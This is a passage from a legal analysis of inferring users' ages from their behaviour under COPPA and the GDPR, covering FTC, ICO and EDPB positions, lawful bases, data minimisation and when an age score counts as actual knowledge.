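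Sperry (2026), in *COPPA, Age Verification, and the FTC’s Enforcement End Run*, raises the more basic objection that the statute contains no exception for collecting a child's data to find out whether she is a child, and that the FTC is inviting conduct the law appears to prohibit. He doesn't claim that the FTC's statement is unconstitutional, since agencies may choose which cases to bring. His objection would be stronger against an amended rule, because a rule can't override the statute it implements. Ferguson evidently thinks the FTC has the power to write such an exception, and the rule already contains nine others.

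Sperry also objects that operators have to screen adults to find children. COPPA does not protect adults' data as such, but the mixed-audience definition restricts collection from "any visitor" before the operator knows who is a child. The statement therefore loosens a limit that also protected adults on mixed-audience services.

EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reproduces a related criticism from David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Greene said that collecting data for age checks poses the same threats COPPA is meant to address. The report that quotes him mentions a breach that may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 Discord users, which a contractor had collected for age-related appeals. Age inference avoids asking most users for documents, but its mistakes can lead to such appeals. EPIC's first response was milder and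 emphasised that the statement requires companies to guard against misuse. Three weeks later, EPIC co-signed the advocacy groups' letter asking the FTC to revise it.

### States, later commissions and the rule review

The statement binds the FTC only loosely, since it creates no rights and the agency can still bring individual cases. It does not bind anyone else. State attorneys general can sue under COPPA on behalf of their residents, and Cooley notes that they may do so even where the FTC has chosen not to. Other laws still apply, including state privacy laws and the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires certain disclosures and consent before a company collects biometric data.

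A later commission could withdraw the 2026 statement without a rulemaking. The FTC has already abandoned at least one policy from the previous administration, which required health apps to tell users about breaches of their medical data (Law360, *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*). A company that builds its age model around the statement risks the FTC changing its position while the model is still in use.

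An amendment to the rule would be more secure, because it would bind the states as well as the FTC. The agency said in February that it intended to begin reviewing how the rule treats age checks "in the coming months". It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026, and Rijo's September explainer still treats the 2025 amendments as the latest. The statement remains in force until the FTC withdraws it or publishes final amendments on age checks.

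A new review of the COPPA Rule could take a long time. The previous one began in July 2019, drew more than 175,000 comments, and produced amendments that took effect in June 2025. A review limited to age checks should be quicker, but the FTC would still have to settle questions it avoided in its statement. The exception Ferguson proposed, for information that an operator collects solely to check age and promptly deletes, would work well for a face scan. To cover behavioural inference, the FTC would also have to decide what a service may do with telemetry that it collects for several purposes and keeps for weeks.

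## Legal grounds for age inference under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the game company needs a lawful basis for running its age model on every player, including adults. Two of the six bases, vital interests and public task, are almost irrelevant here. According to the ICO's *How do we use profiling tools lawfully?*, vital interests generally covers matters of life and death, and public task covers official functions. The other four are consent, contract, legal obligation and legitimate interests.

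### Consent and contract

If the company asks every player for consent to estimate their age from how they play, the girl who registered as 18 can simply tap "yes". She is probably nine and can't consent alone under Article 8, but the company has no reason to seek a parent's consent until the model has run. It could check everyone's age another way first, but that would make the model much less useful.

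Consent must also be freely given. A child who lied about her age has a good reason to refuse, so a model that runs only on players who agree would miss many of the children it is supposed to find. If the company runs the model even when players refuse, it isn't really asking for consent. The ICO also thinks companies are unlikely to offer users a free choice about profiling for safety. Players can withdraw consent at any time, including before the model has enough data to estimate their age.

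Relying on a contract raises a similar problem. Shaffique and van der Hof point out that in many legal systems people under 18 can't make a valid contract by themselves, so a company needs to know a user's age before it can rely on one. They accept that asking for a birth date at sign-up might count as a step towards a contract. A company can't use that argument for a behavioural model, because the model needs a user who already has an account. For adults the contract may be valid, but the company would still have to show that it needs the age model to perform the contract, and a game can run without one.

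### Legal obligation

A company may process personal data if it needs to do so to comply with a legal obligation. Under the EU GDPR, the obligation must come from EU or member state law, and under the UK GDPR, from domestic law. COPPA is a US law and doesn't qualify, so an American company that runs its model on European players to find children for COPPA purposes needs a different legal basis.

In the ICO's view, a company can rely on legal obligation even if the law doesn't mention age models, as long as its overall purpose is to comply with a legal duty, it can identify the provision, and it can't reasonably comply by processing less data. Ofcom and the ICO's joint statement *Age Assurance* (March 2026) gives the example of a pornography site, which can rely on legal obligation for its age checks because the UK's Online Safety Act requires it to use highly effective age assurance.

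An ordinary game or social network has a weaker claim, because the Online Safety Act doesn't require services to set a minimum age. Ofcom told the government in May that the Act also doesn't explicitly require services to use robust checks to keep underage children out, according to *Beyond the OSA / DSA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May.

In the EU, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. Under the same article, this duty doesn't oblige platforms to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor. Shaffique and van der Hof find the exact meaning of that provision unclear and read it as a possible sign that age checks should be privacy-friendly. Either way, it gives little support to a claim that the Act requires profiling.

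National bans on social media for younger teenagers could create a clearer obligation if they survive in court. Inside Privacy's *Age assurance* reports that the French Constitutional Council struck down a ban for under-15s partly because the legislature had not provided legal safeguards for privacy in the age checks that the ban would have required. Even a valid ban would justify age inference only if inference were necessary to enforce it.

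### The legitimate-interests test applied to TikTok

Most companies will therefore have to consider relying on legitimate interests. The law firm Wiggin (2024) reports that the ICO's current opinion on age assurance names legitimate interests and legal obligation as the two most likely legal bases. To rely on legitimate interests, a company has to identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that users' interests and rights don't override it.

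TikTok's European model, which looks for users under 13, is a good test case because TikTok has disclosed what the model is for and what happens after it flags a user. We assume that TikTok relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground for using the model.

The first step is fairly easy to satisfy. Shaffique and van der Hof accept that a company can have a legitimate interest in setting and enforcing a minimum age. TikTok also uses the predictions to improve its technology, which is a separate purpose that needs its own justification.

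Necessity is harder to show. The Court of Justice asks whether a company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less. TikTok has at least three alternatives: acting only on users' reports and on posts in which children reveal their age, checking ages more strictly at sign-up, or keeping the model but giving it less data.

Relying on reports and posts would be the least intrusive option, but it would probably miss children who don't mention their age. In a comparable example from the ICO, a gaming service may use a profiling tool to find bot accounts that try to defraud players, because player reports proved less accurate and would let it remove the bots only later. TikTok could make the same argument if it had similar evidence, but its published removal counts don't show how many children the model finds that reports would have missed.

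A stricter check at sign-up is a more serious alternative to inferring age from behaviour, because it could stop many of the same children before TikTok recorded anything they watched. TikTok could reply that scanning every user's face is also intrusive, and that estimates of age from faces are unreliable around the age of 13. It may be right, but it has to demonstrate this.

The last step balances TikTok's interest against those of its users. In TikTok's favour, keeping a nine-year-old off a service that isn't designed for her is probably good for her, a moderator makes the decision, the user can appeal, and some of the data consists of videos that people chose to publish. But TikTok analyses the behaviour of adults and teenagers whom it has no reason to suspect of anything. It also describes part of the input only as other behaviour on the platform, so users can't know what to expect. Shaffique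 and van der Hof found that TikTok's November 2023 privacy policy mentioned profiling for age but offered no explanation suited to children.

TikTok probably has a stronger case on the balancing test than on necessity. This matters in the UK, where companies can now use another lawful basis, recognised legitimate interest. According to Mondaq's *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest*, this basis doesn't require a company to balance its interests against those of its users. Finding under-13s might meet its safeguarding condition, but the processing would still have to be necessary.

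### Weak and robust age gates

The UK regulator's view of necessity depends on how a service checks users' ages on entry. The ICO's December 2025 annex, *What we've learned about profiling for age assurance*, distinguishes between a weak age gate, such as a form that asks for a birth date, and a robust one.

If a service bars children under 13 but asks new users only for a birth date, the ICO thinks that profiling everyone to find the children who lied is unlikely to be necessary. Under its guidance, necessary processing has to be more than useful or standard practice, and a company can't make processing necessary just by choosing to run its business in a particular way. A company therefore can't use its own weak age check to justify the profiling.

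The regulator also objects to the delay. A model can't estimate a child's age until she has used the service, and in one group of cases the estimate took at least 4.2 days. In the meantime, the service may recommend harmful content to her or let strangers contact her. It also processes her data the whole time, even though its terms exclude her. Other methods on the market give more certainty sooner.

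Face scans and behavioural age inference both process a child's data before they produce a result, but they differ in how much they process. A face scan uses a single image for a few seconds, while behavioural inference may use several days of searches, videos and friendships. The objection to processing a child's data before knowing her age would be much weaker for a model that could recognise that a user is a child from her first minute of play.

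The necessity test also covers effectiveness, because a company can hardly call a model necessary for finding under-13s if it is bad at finding them. The services in the ICO's review had provided little evidence of effectiveness.

The ICO is more favourable to profiling when a service already has a robust age gate. The service may then use a model to find children who got past the gate, for instance by taking over an older sister's account, or to adjust what users see. It must be able to show that the model is effective and that the profiling is necessary and proportionate.

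The ICO's position became firmer in 2026. In their joint statement, Ofcom and the ICO say that profiling is not currently effective at keeping underage users out of a service, and that a company "will generally have no lawful basis" for processing the data of children below its minimum age. For a minimum age of 13, they suggest facial age estimation, digital ID or one-time photo matching, which compares a user's face with the photograph on a document.

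The ICO (2026) had also written to TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X in March, asking them to strengthen their checks. In May it acknowledged that some were taking or considering further steps. Slaughter and May report that the ICO concluded none had yet introduced the new methods it wanted, and that it has identified 17 high-risk platforms that still rely primarily on declared age. On the ICO's reasoning, TikTok's model would probably fail the necessity test in the UK while TikTok relies on birth dates at sign-up. In the EU, TikTok's consultation with the Irish regulator isn't an approval.

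A company's own terms affect whether its processing is lawful. If the game's terms exclude under-13s, the company probably had no lawful basis for processing two weeks of the nine-year-old's telemetry, even if it had never run an age model. Slaughter and May suggest that companies remove age limits they don't need, and give the example of a website about pensions, but a company whose game appeals to children can't solve the problem so easily.

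If the game admits children of all ages, the company can have a lawful basis for letting a child play, and it uses the model to choose the right settings. But the UK's Children's Code, a statutory code on how online services should treat under-18s, lets a service either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risk or give everyone the protections meant for children. If the company could turn off personalised advertising for all its players, it has to explain why it needs to find out which of them are children, and a regulator is unlikely to find lost revenue a compelling reason.

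### Stricter views in the EU

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out principles in its *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025). The statement covers age assurance in general and doesn't discuss behavioural inference as a separate method.

The Board wants safety measures to be the least intrusive available and always effective. It says, for example, that a service would fail the tests of necessity and proportionality if it checked every user's age for all its content, including content that is suitable for everyone and carries no risk. By the same reasoning, a game with one risky chat room should probably check ages when players enter that room before it starts estimating every player's age from their behaviour.

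Another principle is that age assurance "should not provide additional means" to identify, locate, profile or track people. The more plausible reading is that a company may work out someone's age but may not use the process to learn other things about her, because the Board explains the principle mostly in terms of unrelated purposes, such as personalised advertising. A literal reading could rule out age inference altogether, since inference is itself a form of profiling. A video platform that already recommends videos from viewing history might gain little extra ability to profile people by deriving an age band from the same records. A learning app that started logging typing rhythm for its age model would be much harder to defend, because it would gain a new way to recognise its pupils.

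Shaffique and van der Hof, of Leiden University, go further than either regulator and argue that behavioural profiling for age is unlikely to be proportionate and effective, because it needs more data than other methods and produces only an estimate. They also report that the Spanish data protection authority regards user profiling as unnecessary for age assurance. Australia's online safety regulator takes a position closer to the ICO's, and has suggested that profiling may be appropriate as a second layer on some platforms.

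The Leiden analysis relies heavily on there being better alternatives, particularly zero-knowledge proofs. With these, an independent organisation checks a user's age, and she can then prove cryptographically to a service that she is above a threshold without revealing anything else. The European Data Protection Board recommends making such methods available where age checks may involve high risks to privacy.

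This alternative is convincing for the age of 18, since most adults have a document to base the proof on. It is less convincing for the age of 13, because many 13-year-olds have no suitable document. Shaffique and van der Hof note that the EU's planned digital identity wallets could help if they become available to children. Until then, the main alternative to inference at that age is often a face estimate, which is also uncertain. The case against age inference is therefore weakest at the ages that matter most for parental consent, although inference also performs poorly at those ages.

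### Data minimisation and the impact assessment

Even with a lawful basis, a company must use only the data it needs for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. This applies first to the inferred age. If the game company only needs to know whether a player is under 13, it shouldn't store an estimate of 9.2 years or a chart of how the estimate changed each week. The European Data Protection Board recommends collecting only the age-related fact that the purpose requires, such as whether the user is over or under an age limit.

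Choosing which data to give the model is harder, because more data often makes it more accurate. *Mapping age assurance typologies and requirements* (Shaffique and van der Hof, 2024) describes this as a conflict between accuracy and privacy. A company can measure how much each type of data improves accuracy by removing one type at a time and testing the model again. If the model identifies 80% of children with access to private messages and 79% without it, using the messages is hard to justify.

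The company must also keep age data separate from its other business. The European Data Protection Board doesn't want companies to use information from age checks for personalised advertising. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive expressly prohibits video-sharing platforms from making commercial use of minors' data that they process to protect minors.

Shaffique and van der Hof think it plausible that platforms derive age estimates from profiles they already keep for commercial reasons. If so, an age model might depend on an advertising profile of a nine-year-old that the company had no right to build, and calling the age estimate a safety measure wouldn't make that profile lawful.

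A company that infers players' ages from their behaviour will almost certainly need to complete a data protection impact assessment first, because Article 35 of the GDPR requires one for processing that is likely to create a high risk. The ICO's current opinion, *Age assurance*, lists large-scale profiling and invisible processing among the high risks to children. A model that scores every player in the background usually involves both.

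The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks, and set out measures to reduce them. The game company would list the touches, messages and session times it uses and compare the model with a face scan and with child-safe settings for everyone. It would also need to estimate how many children the model would miss and how many adults it would flag. In the UK, the same document can serve as the record of the legitimate-interests test. If the company can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it begins the processing.

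Companies don't have to publish these assessments, but one that contained no error rates for the age model could hardly be adequate.

### Reading data from a device

Some age models also need permission under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which covers storing information on a user's device or reading information already there. The UK version is the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR). The ICO's *How does PECR apply to profiling tools?* explains that the UK rule applies even if the information isn't personal data, and that a company must comply with it before turning to the UK GDPR.

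The rule generally requires consent that meets the GDPR's standard. The exemption most relevant to an age model covers access strictly necessary to provide the service the user asked for. It can also cover access a company needs to comply with another law, but only if there is no other reasonable and proportionate way to comply.

An age model that uses only searches and messages on the company's servers may not involve the user's device, but one that reads a device identifier probably does. Touch data is less clear. A game must respond to touches to work, so a company that reuses them to estimate age has a better argument than one that reads the phone's motion sensors solely for that purpose. The ICO expects a service that uses cookies for age assurance to have evidence that the cookies are essential.

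When no exemption applies, a company needs consent to read the device, and the ICO tells companies in that position to rely on consent for the later processing of that personal data as well. A company that chose legitimate interests to avoid asking a nine-year-old for consent may therefore still have to ask her.

Running the model on the device may not remove the need for consent. The European Data Protection Board favours local processing because the company sees less of the user's data, and under COPPA the company might not be collecting the touch data at all. But the ePrivacy rule concerns access to the device, so an app that stores an age score on a child's tablet and later reads it may need consent even if the touch data never leaves the tablet. The ICO's general guidance on storage and access technologies became final in April 2026, according to WiredGov's *Final storage and access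 technologies guidance published* (2026).

### Monitoring everyone to find a minority

The strongest objection to age inference is that a company has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find a small number of children. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, the model analysed about 40 other people for each child it found.

The ICO's preferred arrangement makes this ratio worse. Suppose the service adds a robust gate that stops 90% of the 30,000 children and none of the other users. Only 3,000 children remain, and the same model flags 2,400 of them. It still analyses 970,000 other people, now about 400 for each child it flags, and wrongly flags 19,400 of them, so its precision falls from 55% to 11%. A better gate makes profiling easier to defend as a second layer but leaves fewer children for it to find. The company could run the model only on reported accounts or raise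 the threshold for a flag.

In *Age Assurance for the Children's Code* (2021), an opinion it replaced in 2024, the ICO said that age assurance must not increase the overall risk to users. It also told companies to consider whether the potential harm to children was serious enough to justify continuing to monitor users.

Supporters of inference reply that social networks already record what people watch to recommend more of it, so deriving an age band from those records may add little intrusion. Inference also spares most users from showing a passport or scanning their face, which helps people who have no documents. Shaffique and van der Hof report that the ICO has said behavioural profiling may be more privacy-friendly than checking official documents.

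Sparing users from showing a service their documents is a limited advantage of age inference, because face estimates and cryptographic proofs do the same, and some of the people whom a model flags by mistake will have to produce a document. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a company that reuses data for a new purpose must also generally show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, unless it has consent or a specific law to rely on. Shaffique and van der Hof warn that age models give companies a reason to collect more data to improve accuracy. They cite research in which children and parents rarely liked the method, and had stronger reservations when it used private messages.

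Companies could settle much of this disagreement with evidence they haven't published. The most useful figure would be how many under-13s a model finds who got past a robust age gate and whom user reports would have missed, along with how long it takes to find them. Comparing the model with facial age estimation on the same group of 11- to 14-year-olds would show which method makes fewer mistakes around the age limit and how much data each needs. Companies could also disclose how many adults had to prove their age because a model wrongly flagged them.

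The claim about reuse is the easiest to test, because a company could list the behavioural data it would stop collecting, or delete sooner, if it switched off its age model. If the list were empty, the extra intrusion would be fairly small. If it included months of messages or a record of every keystroke, the company would have built new surveillance of all its users and would need much better results to justify it.

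## When an inferred age counts as knowledge under COPPA

The game company's model has estimated that the player who registered as 18 is probably nine. The company's obligations under COPPA depend on what kind of service the game is. If it is for a general audience, they also depend on whether the estimate gives the company "actual knowledge" that she is a child.

### Services directed to children

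If children are the game's primary audience, every player counts as a child under COPPA, whatever age the company's model estimates. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in its 2026 enforcement statement that it has not changed this position. Even if the model estimates a 99% probability that a player is 35, that player still gets COPPA's protections.

A mixed-audience game is a harder case. Under the 2025 amendments, it does not count as child-directed for any visitor "not identified as under 13". The old rule, as the FTC describes it, referred to visitors who "identify themselves as under 13". The player in the example never did, so the company could have argued under the old wording that it could rely on the birth date she gave. The new wording leaves open who must identify the visitor as under 13.

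A confident estimate of nine probably brings the player under COPPA, whatever age she typed. The amendments to this definition let a mixed-audience operator sort visitors without asking them anything, and in that case only the operator can identify a child. It would be strange if a model's score counted when the operator ran the model on a visitor's arrival but not two weeks later. The company can still argue otherwise, because the FTC said it did not intend the amendments to change the rule's substance, and its commentary still refers in places to visitors who "identify as under 13".

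Ability may not be a good enough guide to age for sorting visitors. In their answers to frequently asked questions, FTC staff reject the idea of an app setting a maths problem instead of asking visitors their age, because many children under 13 can do complex maths and some older people can't. The app may set the problem in addition to asking. These answers still describe the 2013 rule and do not bind the Commission, but a learning app that infers age mainly from test performance has much the same weakness.

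### From the statute to footnote 9

The statute applies to a general-audience service only if the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. The COPPA Rule doesn't define "actual knowledge", so the term's meaning comes mostly from the FTC's examples.

In its guide for general-audience businesses, the Federal Trade Commission says an operator has actual knowledge if it asks for and receives information from a user that allows it to determine the user's age. A birth date is the obvious example, but an answer to "What grade are you in?" or a choice of "elementary school" from a list may also be enough.

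An operator can also gain knowledge of a child's age without asking for it. FTC staff give the examples of a worried parent telling the company that her child is using the service and a responsible employee seeing a child's post. However, the FTC has held since 1999 that general-audience operators have no duty to investigate their visitors' ages. If an operator asks for ages in a neutral way, it may rely on the answers even when they are false.

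In 2025 the FTC applied the idea to signals from other companies. Many advertising businesses flag data to tell their partners that it is associated with a child. The FTC wrote that companies receiving these flags "have actual knowledge that the individual user is a child". The recipient hasn't asked the user anything, and possibly nobody else has either. A site aimed primarily at children has reason to flag every visitor, and some of those visitors will presumably be parents. The FTC therefore treats such a flag as knowledge even though it is sometimes wrong.

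Footnote 9 of the Federal Trade Commission's 2026 enforcement statement addresses age models most directly. It gives the example of a general-audience operator whose age-verification tool identifies a user as 11, and the Commission concludes that the operator then has actual knowledge that she is a child. The statement counts inference as age verification, so a behavioural model can give an operator actual knowledge in the same way.

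The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, does not see this as a new obligation. In his view, age checks help companies identify when their existing obligations apply. That is formally correct, but it makes little practical difference to a company that had no COPPA duties towards a player until an age score triggered all of them.

A footnote in an enforcement policy doesn't bind a court, which would interpret the statute itself. But a company that ignored its own model's estimate that a user was 11 would be relying on a court to disagree with the FTC, which enforces COPPA.

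### Probabilities, labels and unread scores

An inferred age of 11 is an easy case. Most models produce a probability or a broad age band, and it is much less clear when these count as knowledge under COPPA.

Suppose the model gives a player a 0.55 probability of being under 13. One can argue that this counts as knowledge because the FTC has never required certainty. It accepts a typed birth date as knowledge even though the date can be false, and an advertising flag even though the flag can be attached to an adult. If the model's scores are well calibrated, the player is more likely than not a child, and civil courts decide most disputed facts on that standard.

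But a dispute can be decided on the balance of probabilities without anyone knowing the answer. If a score of 0.55 were enough for knowledge, the company would "know" something false about 45 of every 100 players with that score. It may know that about 55 of them are children, but FTC staff ask whether an operator knows that a particular visitor is a child.

A comparison with a weaker standard also favours the company. Some laws and bills apply to a company that acts with "willful disregard" of a user's age. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) predicts that, even under this standard, courts will require proof that the company believed there was a high probability that the user was a minor and deliberately avoided finding out. A score of 0.55 is hardly a high probability. It would be odd if that score were too low for willful disregard but amounted to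 actual knowledge, which is supposed to be harder to prove.

A score of 0.55 is therefore probably not actual knowledge by itself. How the company uses the score may matter more than the number. If it labels everyone above 0.5 "under 13" and restricts their chat, it has identified them as children by its own standard, and would find it hard to tell the FTC that it didn't know. If it uses 0.55 as a reason to ask for a face scan, it is treating the score as a suspicion, though this is harder to argue if it leaves flagged players in a queue for months. A test based on conduct is also flawed, because a company could delay having actual knowledge by setting its threshold at 0.99, and the FTC has not specified what score would be enough.

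Most deployed models produce an "under 18" label, which is even weaker evidence. In the earlier example of a model that flags minors, only about 13% of flagged users were under 13, so the label alone gives the company no good reason to think that a player is a child as COPPA defines the term.

The best reply is to examine the estimate behind the label. If a model estimates that a player is nine and the software then stores only "under 18", the company had the more precise answer and discarded it. The FTC's example depends on what the mechanism identified, not on what the company chose to record. Other facts can also supplement the label. FTC staff suggest that a post in which a child mentions attending elementary school could lead an operator to know that she is a child, even if she never states her age.

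FTC staff say that if a child reveals her age in a post and nobody in the organisation is aware of it, the operator may not have actual knowledge. An age score that no employee has read is similar, because knowledge traditionally belongs to people. JD Supra's *COPPA Update* summarises an older version of the staff's answers, under which an advertising network could make what an employee learned less likely to count against it by prominently publishing a way to contact it about COPPA.

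There are two good replies. First, FTC staff treat a post differently if the operator monitors posts, and running an age model on every player is very similar to monitoring. Second, the advertising flags are an even closer comparison. Software processes them by the million, presumably without anyone reading them, and the FTC still says they give the recipient actual knowledge.

The second view is stronger, at least for a clear score that the company stores on an account. A company builds an age model so that its software can act on the result without a human reading it, and it can hardly claim ignorance because nobody read it. The argument doesn't extend to raw telemetry from which someone could have worked out an age. It also shouldn't extend to a recommendation model that has learned that certain players like certain games, even if most of those players are nine, because the company never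 used that model to estimate age.

### Conflicting ages and scores held by vendors

The company's most natural defence is that the player declared an age of 18. FTC staff say that an operator may rely on the age a user enters, and this assurance would be of little use if any contrary signal could override it. An age inferred from behaviour can also be wrong, because models make mistakes and some adults play like children.

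But the same staff answer adds that COPPA's requirements apply if the operator "later determines that a particular user is a child". A company may therefore rely on a false birth date that it has no reason to doubt, but only until it learns the truth. The dispute is over whether a model's estimate counts as such a determination. A confident estimate of nine probably does. An estimate of 12.8 is close enough to 13 to be within almost any model's margin of error, so the birth date the user entered should probably prevail.

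The declared age is also evidence, since most people who say they are 18 are not nine. Some models, including ChatGPT's, already use it as an input. If a company's model has taken the declared birth date into account and still estimates that a user is probably nine, the company can't use the same birth date again to discount that estimate.

The conflict is simpler to resolve when a user says she is 11 and the model estimates that she is 20. According to the FTC, her answer has already given the operator actual knowledge. A guess based on her behaviour is a poor reason to disregard that answer.

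An outside company might run the model, store the estimated age and tell the game company only whether to show a player an age check. The game company can then say that it never received the estimate. The FTC's remark about advertising flags applies to companies that receive such flags, and COPPA cases normally depend on the operator's own knowledge.

This defence depends on why the vendor has the score. If the game company hired the vendor to find children, the vendor is doing the company's work with the company's data. Footnote 9 covers an operator that "uses" an age-verification mechanism, and most mechanisms on the market come from vendors. A contract that lets the vendor identify a nine-year-old but forbids it to tell the company looks like a way to avoid knowledge, and a court might well treat the vendor's knowledge as the operator's.

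By contrast, the game company has no duty to look for a score that an advertising company or data broker has given the player for its own purposes. A general warning may not give a company actual knowledge either. Hunton's *FTC Issues Updated COPPA FAQs* reports the staff's earlier view that an advertising network probably doesn't gain actual knowledge just by receiving an advocacy group's list of supposedly child-directed websites, and needn't investigate. An outside score for a named account is more specific than such a list, and it starts to resemble the flags once the game company receives it.

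### What companies allegedly knew

The best-known COPPA cases about internal signals ended in settlements, so they are much better evidence of what governments were willing to allege than of what the law requires.

In 2019 the company behind Musical.ly, the video app that became TikTok, settled with the FTC. The FTC alleged, among other things, that many users gave their ages or school grades in their profiles and that parents had sent thousands of complaints. These are close to the FTC staff's standard examples, which are a child's own statement and a parent's report.

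In the case against Google and YouTube later that year, the FTC and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube knew particular channels were directed to children. Part of their evidence was that it had promoted its popularity with children to toy companies. COPPA covers a third party that knows it is collecting personal information directly from users of a child-directed service, so the authorities didn't need to show that YouTube knew any viewer's age. A platform can therefore acquire duties under COPPA by classifying content as child-directed, even if it doesn't estimate users' ages.

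The Justice Department sued TikTok and its parent company ByteDance in August 2024. The department alleged that they knowingly let children under 13 create accounts without parental consent, collected extensive data from them and failed to honour parents' requests to delete it, according to JURIST's *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children’s privacy* (2026). The FTC, which had investigated the company, said TikTok had also violated the Musical.ly order.

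TikTok settled on 21 August 2026 without admitting wrongdoing (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), so the case produced no judgment on what TikTok knew. According to PPC Land's *TikTok pays $400 million* (2026), TikTok pays $300 million immediately and another $100 million if the court vacates the 2019 order. The settlement doesn't void that order by itself, as MLex (2026) clarified in a correction to its story. The law firm Duane Morris says TikTok remains subject to COPPA whether or not the court vacates the order.

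The states' case against Meta came closest to producing a ruling on when an inferred age counts as knowledge under COPPA. Attorneys general of 29 states alleged that Facebook and Instagram collected data from under-13s without notice or consent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Meta looked for such users. Meta suspended Facebook accounts whose owners tried to change their birth date to one under 13, had people review reports, and linked accounts to others it had already identified as belonging to the same child. Some of this linking was "soft-matching", which presumably means inferring that two accounts have the same owner from similarities between them.

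In June 2026 the court found it undisputed that Meta had not met COPPA's notice and consent requirements, but left for trial whether Meta had to meet them. The Daily Journal's headline, *Judge finds Meta violated child privacy law* (2026), therefore overstates the ruling, because Meta violated COPPA only if those requirements applied to it.

According to MLex, the states argued at trial, citing internal memos, that Meta had actual knowledge of under-13s on its platforms and was also "willfully blind" to them. Meta's head of safety had told Congress in 2021 that the company had removed some 600,000 under-13 accounts in three months. That figure is evidence that Meta knew children were getting in, but also that it acted on the ones it found. It does not directly show whether Meta knew the age of any user who remained.

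MLex describes the states' trial against Meta as the first on a COPPA claim. The judge was going to decide that claim herself, but PBS reports that Meta settled with the states about a week after the trial began in August. The most important questions for age models, such as whether a soft match or a confident score counts as knowledge, went unanswered.

### The incentive not to look

A general-audience operator that builds an age model to protect children may take on thousands of duties at once, because the model produces scores that could become knowledge. An operator without a model has no such scores. FTC staff put the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. If a model correctly flagged 24,000 children, as in the earlier example, and the company did nothing, the theoretical maximum would be about $1.27 billion, even at one violation per child. A company's lawyers will calculate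 this maximum before its engineers train the model, although actual penalties depend on many factors and are usually a small fraction of it.

Aggregate scores can also affect whether a service counts as directed to children, because the FTC considers reliable evidence of the service's actual audience. If a model shows that 40% of a supposedly general-audience game's players are under 13, the FTC could argue that the game was child-directed all along and that the actual-knowledge test therefore doesn't protect the company.

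The FTC considered reducing this risk by exempting services that analyse their audience and find that only a small percentage are children. One of the industry programmes that certify COPPA compliance supported the exemption because it would let companies investigate their audiences without fear of gathering evidence against themselves. Most commenters who addressed the question opposed it, some because companies might manipulate the data and others because it would encourage more data collection. The FTC dropped the idea in 2025.

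The 2026 enforcement statement reduces the legal risk of collecting data for an age check if a company meets six conditions, but footnote 9 increases the legal consequences of the result. A company that wants to avoid learning which users are under 13 could build a model that only separates adults from minors. Many companies have good reasons for choosing 18 as the threshold, including the requirements of other laws, but this choice also minimises their exposure under COPPA.

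A company that deliberately avoids learning its users' ages already runs some legal risk under COPPA. The states argued wilful blindness against Meta under the existing statute, and American courts treat it as equivalent to knowledge in some other areas of law. If a court accepted the argument, a company that shut down a model for finding too many children would be at serious risk of being treated as knowing about them.

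### How a different knowledge standard would change this

Congress is considering a broader test. The Senate passed its version of the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0) by unanimous consent in March 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House included its own version in the KIDS Act, which it passed on 29 June.

The House version would cover an operator that knew or "should have known" a user's age. The Future of Privacy Forum's *June 2026 Redline Comparison* (2026) notes that an earlier draft kept the actual knowledge standard for most companies and applied wilful disregard only to large social media platforms. The Senate has preferred knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", a phrase used in its drafts of COPPA 2.0 and in its Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a separate bill on protective default settings. Tech Policy Press'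 *Bipartisan smorgasbord of children's online safety legislation passes the House* considers the House wording probably close to the Senate's.

The Congressional Research Service expects courts to read "should have known" as constructive knowledge, which covers what a reasonably diligent person would have learned. Some states already go beyond actual knowledge. California's consumer privacy law, for example, treats a business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age as having actual knowledge of it. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a growing trend among states towards constructive knowledge.

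The table applies the three standards to the nine-year-old who registered as 18. The entries are predictions, since courts have not decided these cases.

| What the company did | Actual knowledge | Wilful disregard | Should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its model confidently identified her as nine | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| It saw strong signs that she was a child and excluded her from the model | Doubtful | Likely | Very likely |
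| It stored her messages about third grade but never analysed them | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| It had two weeks of touches and never built a model | No | No | Arguable |

A new law would matter most for the last row. If comparable games routinely ran age models, a lawyer could argue that a diligent company would have run one too. The sponsors of KOSA tried to prevent this argument with a provision that the bill doesn't require age verification, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some commenters think platforms would need it anyway to comply. The lawyer's argument would be stronger for a seven-year-old than for a twelve-year-old, because a diligent company with a good model would still miss many twelve-year-olds.

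COPPA 2.0 would also change what a company knows when it labels a user "under 18". The House version has one set of rules to protect children under 14 and another for teenagers from 14 to 17, so a company that infers that a user is a minor would know that one of the two applies, even if it couldn't tell which.

Neither chamber had accepted the other's text by the summer. Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that a Senate committee sent KOSA to the floor on 5 August, with differences from the House still to resolve. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, so actual knowledge remains the test.

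### What the company must do once it knows

FTC staff say that once a general-audience operator knows a particular user is a child, it must either meet COPPA's notice and consent requirements or delete the child's information. Operators that discover they are violating COPPA must also stop collecting, using and disclosing children's personal information until they fix the problem.

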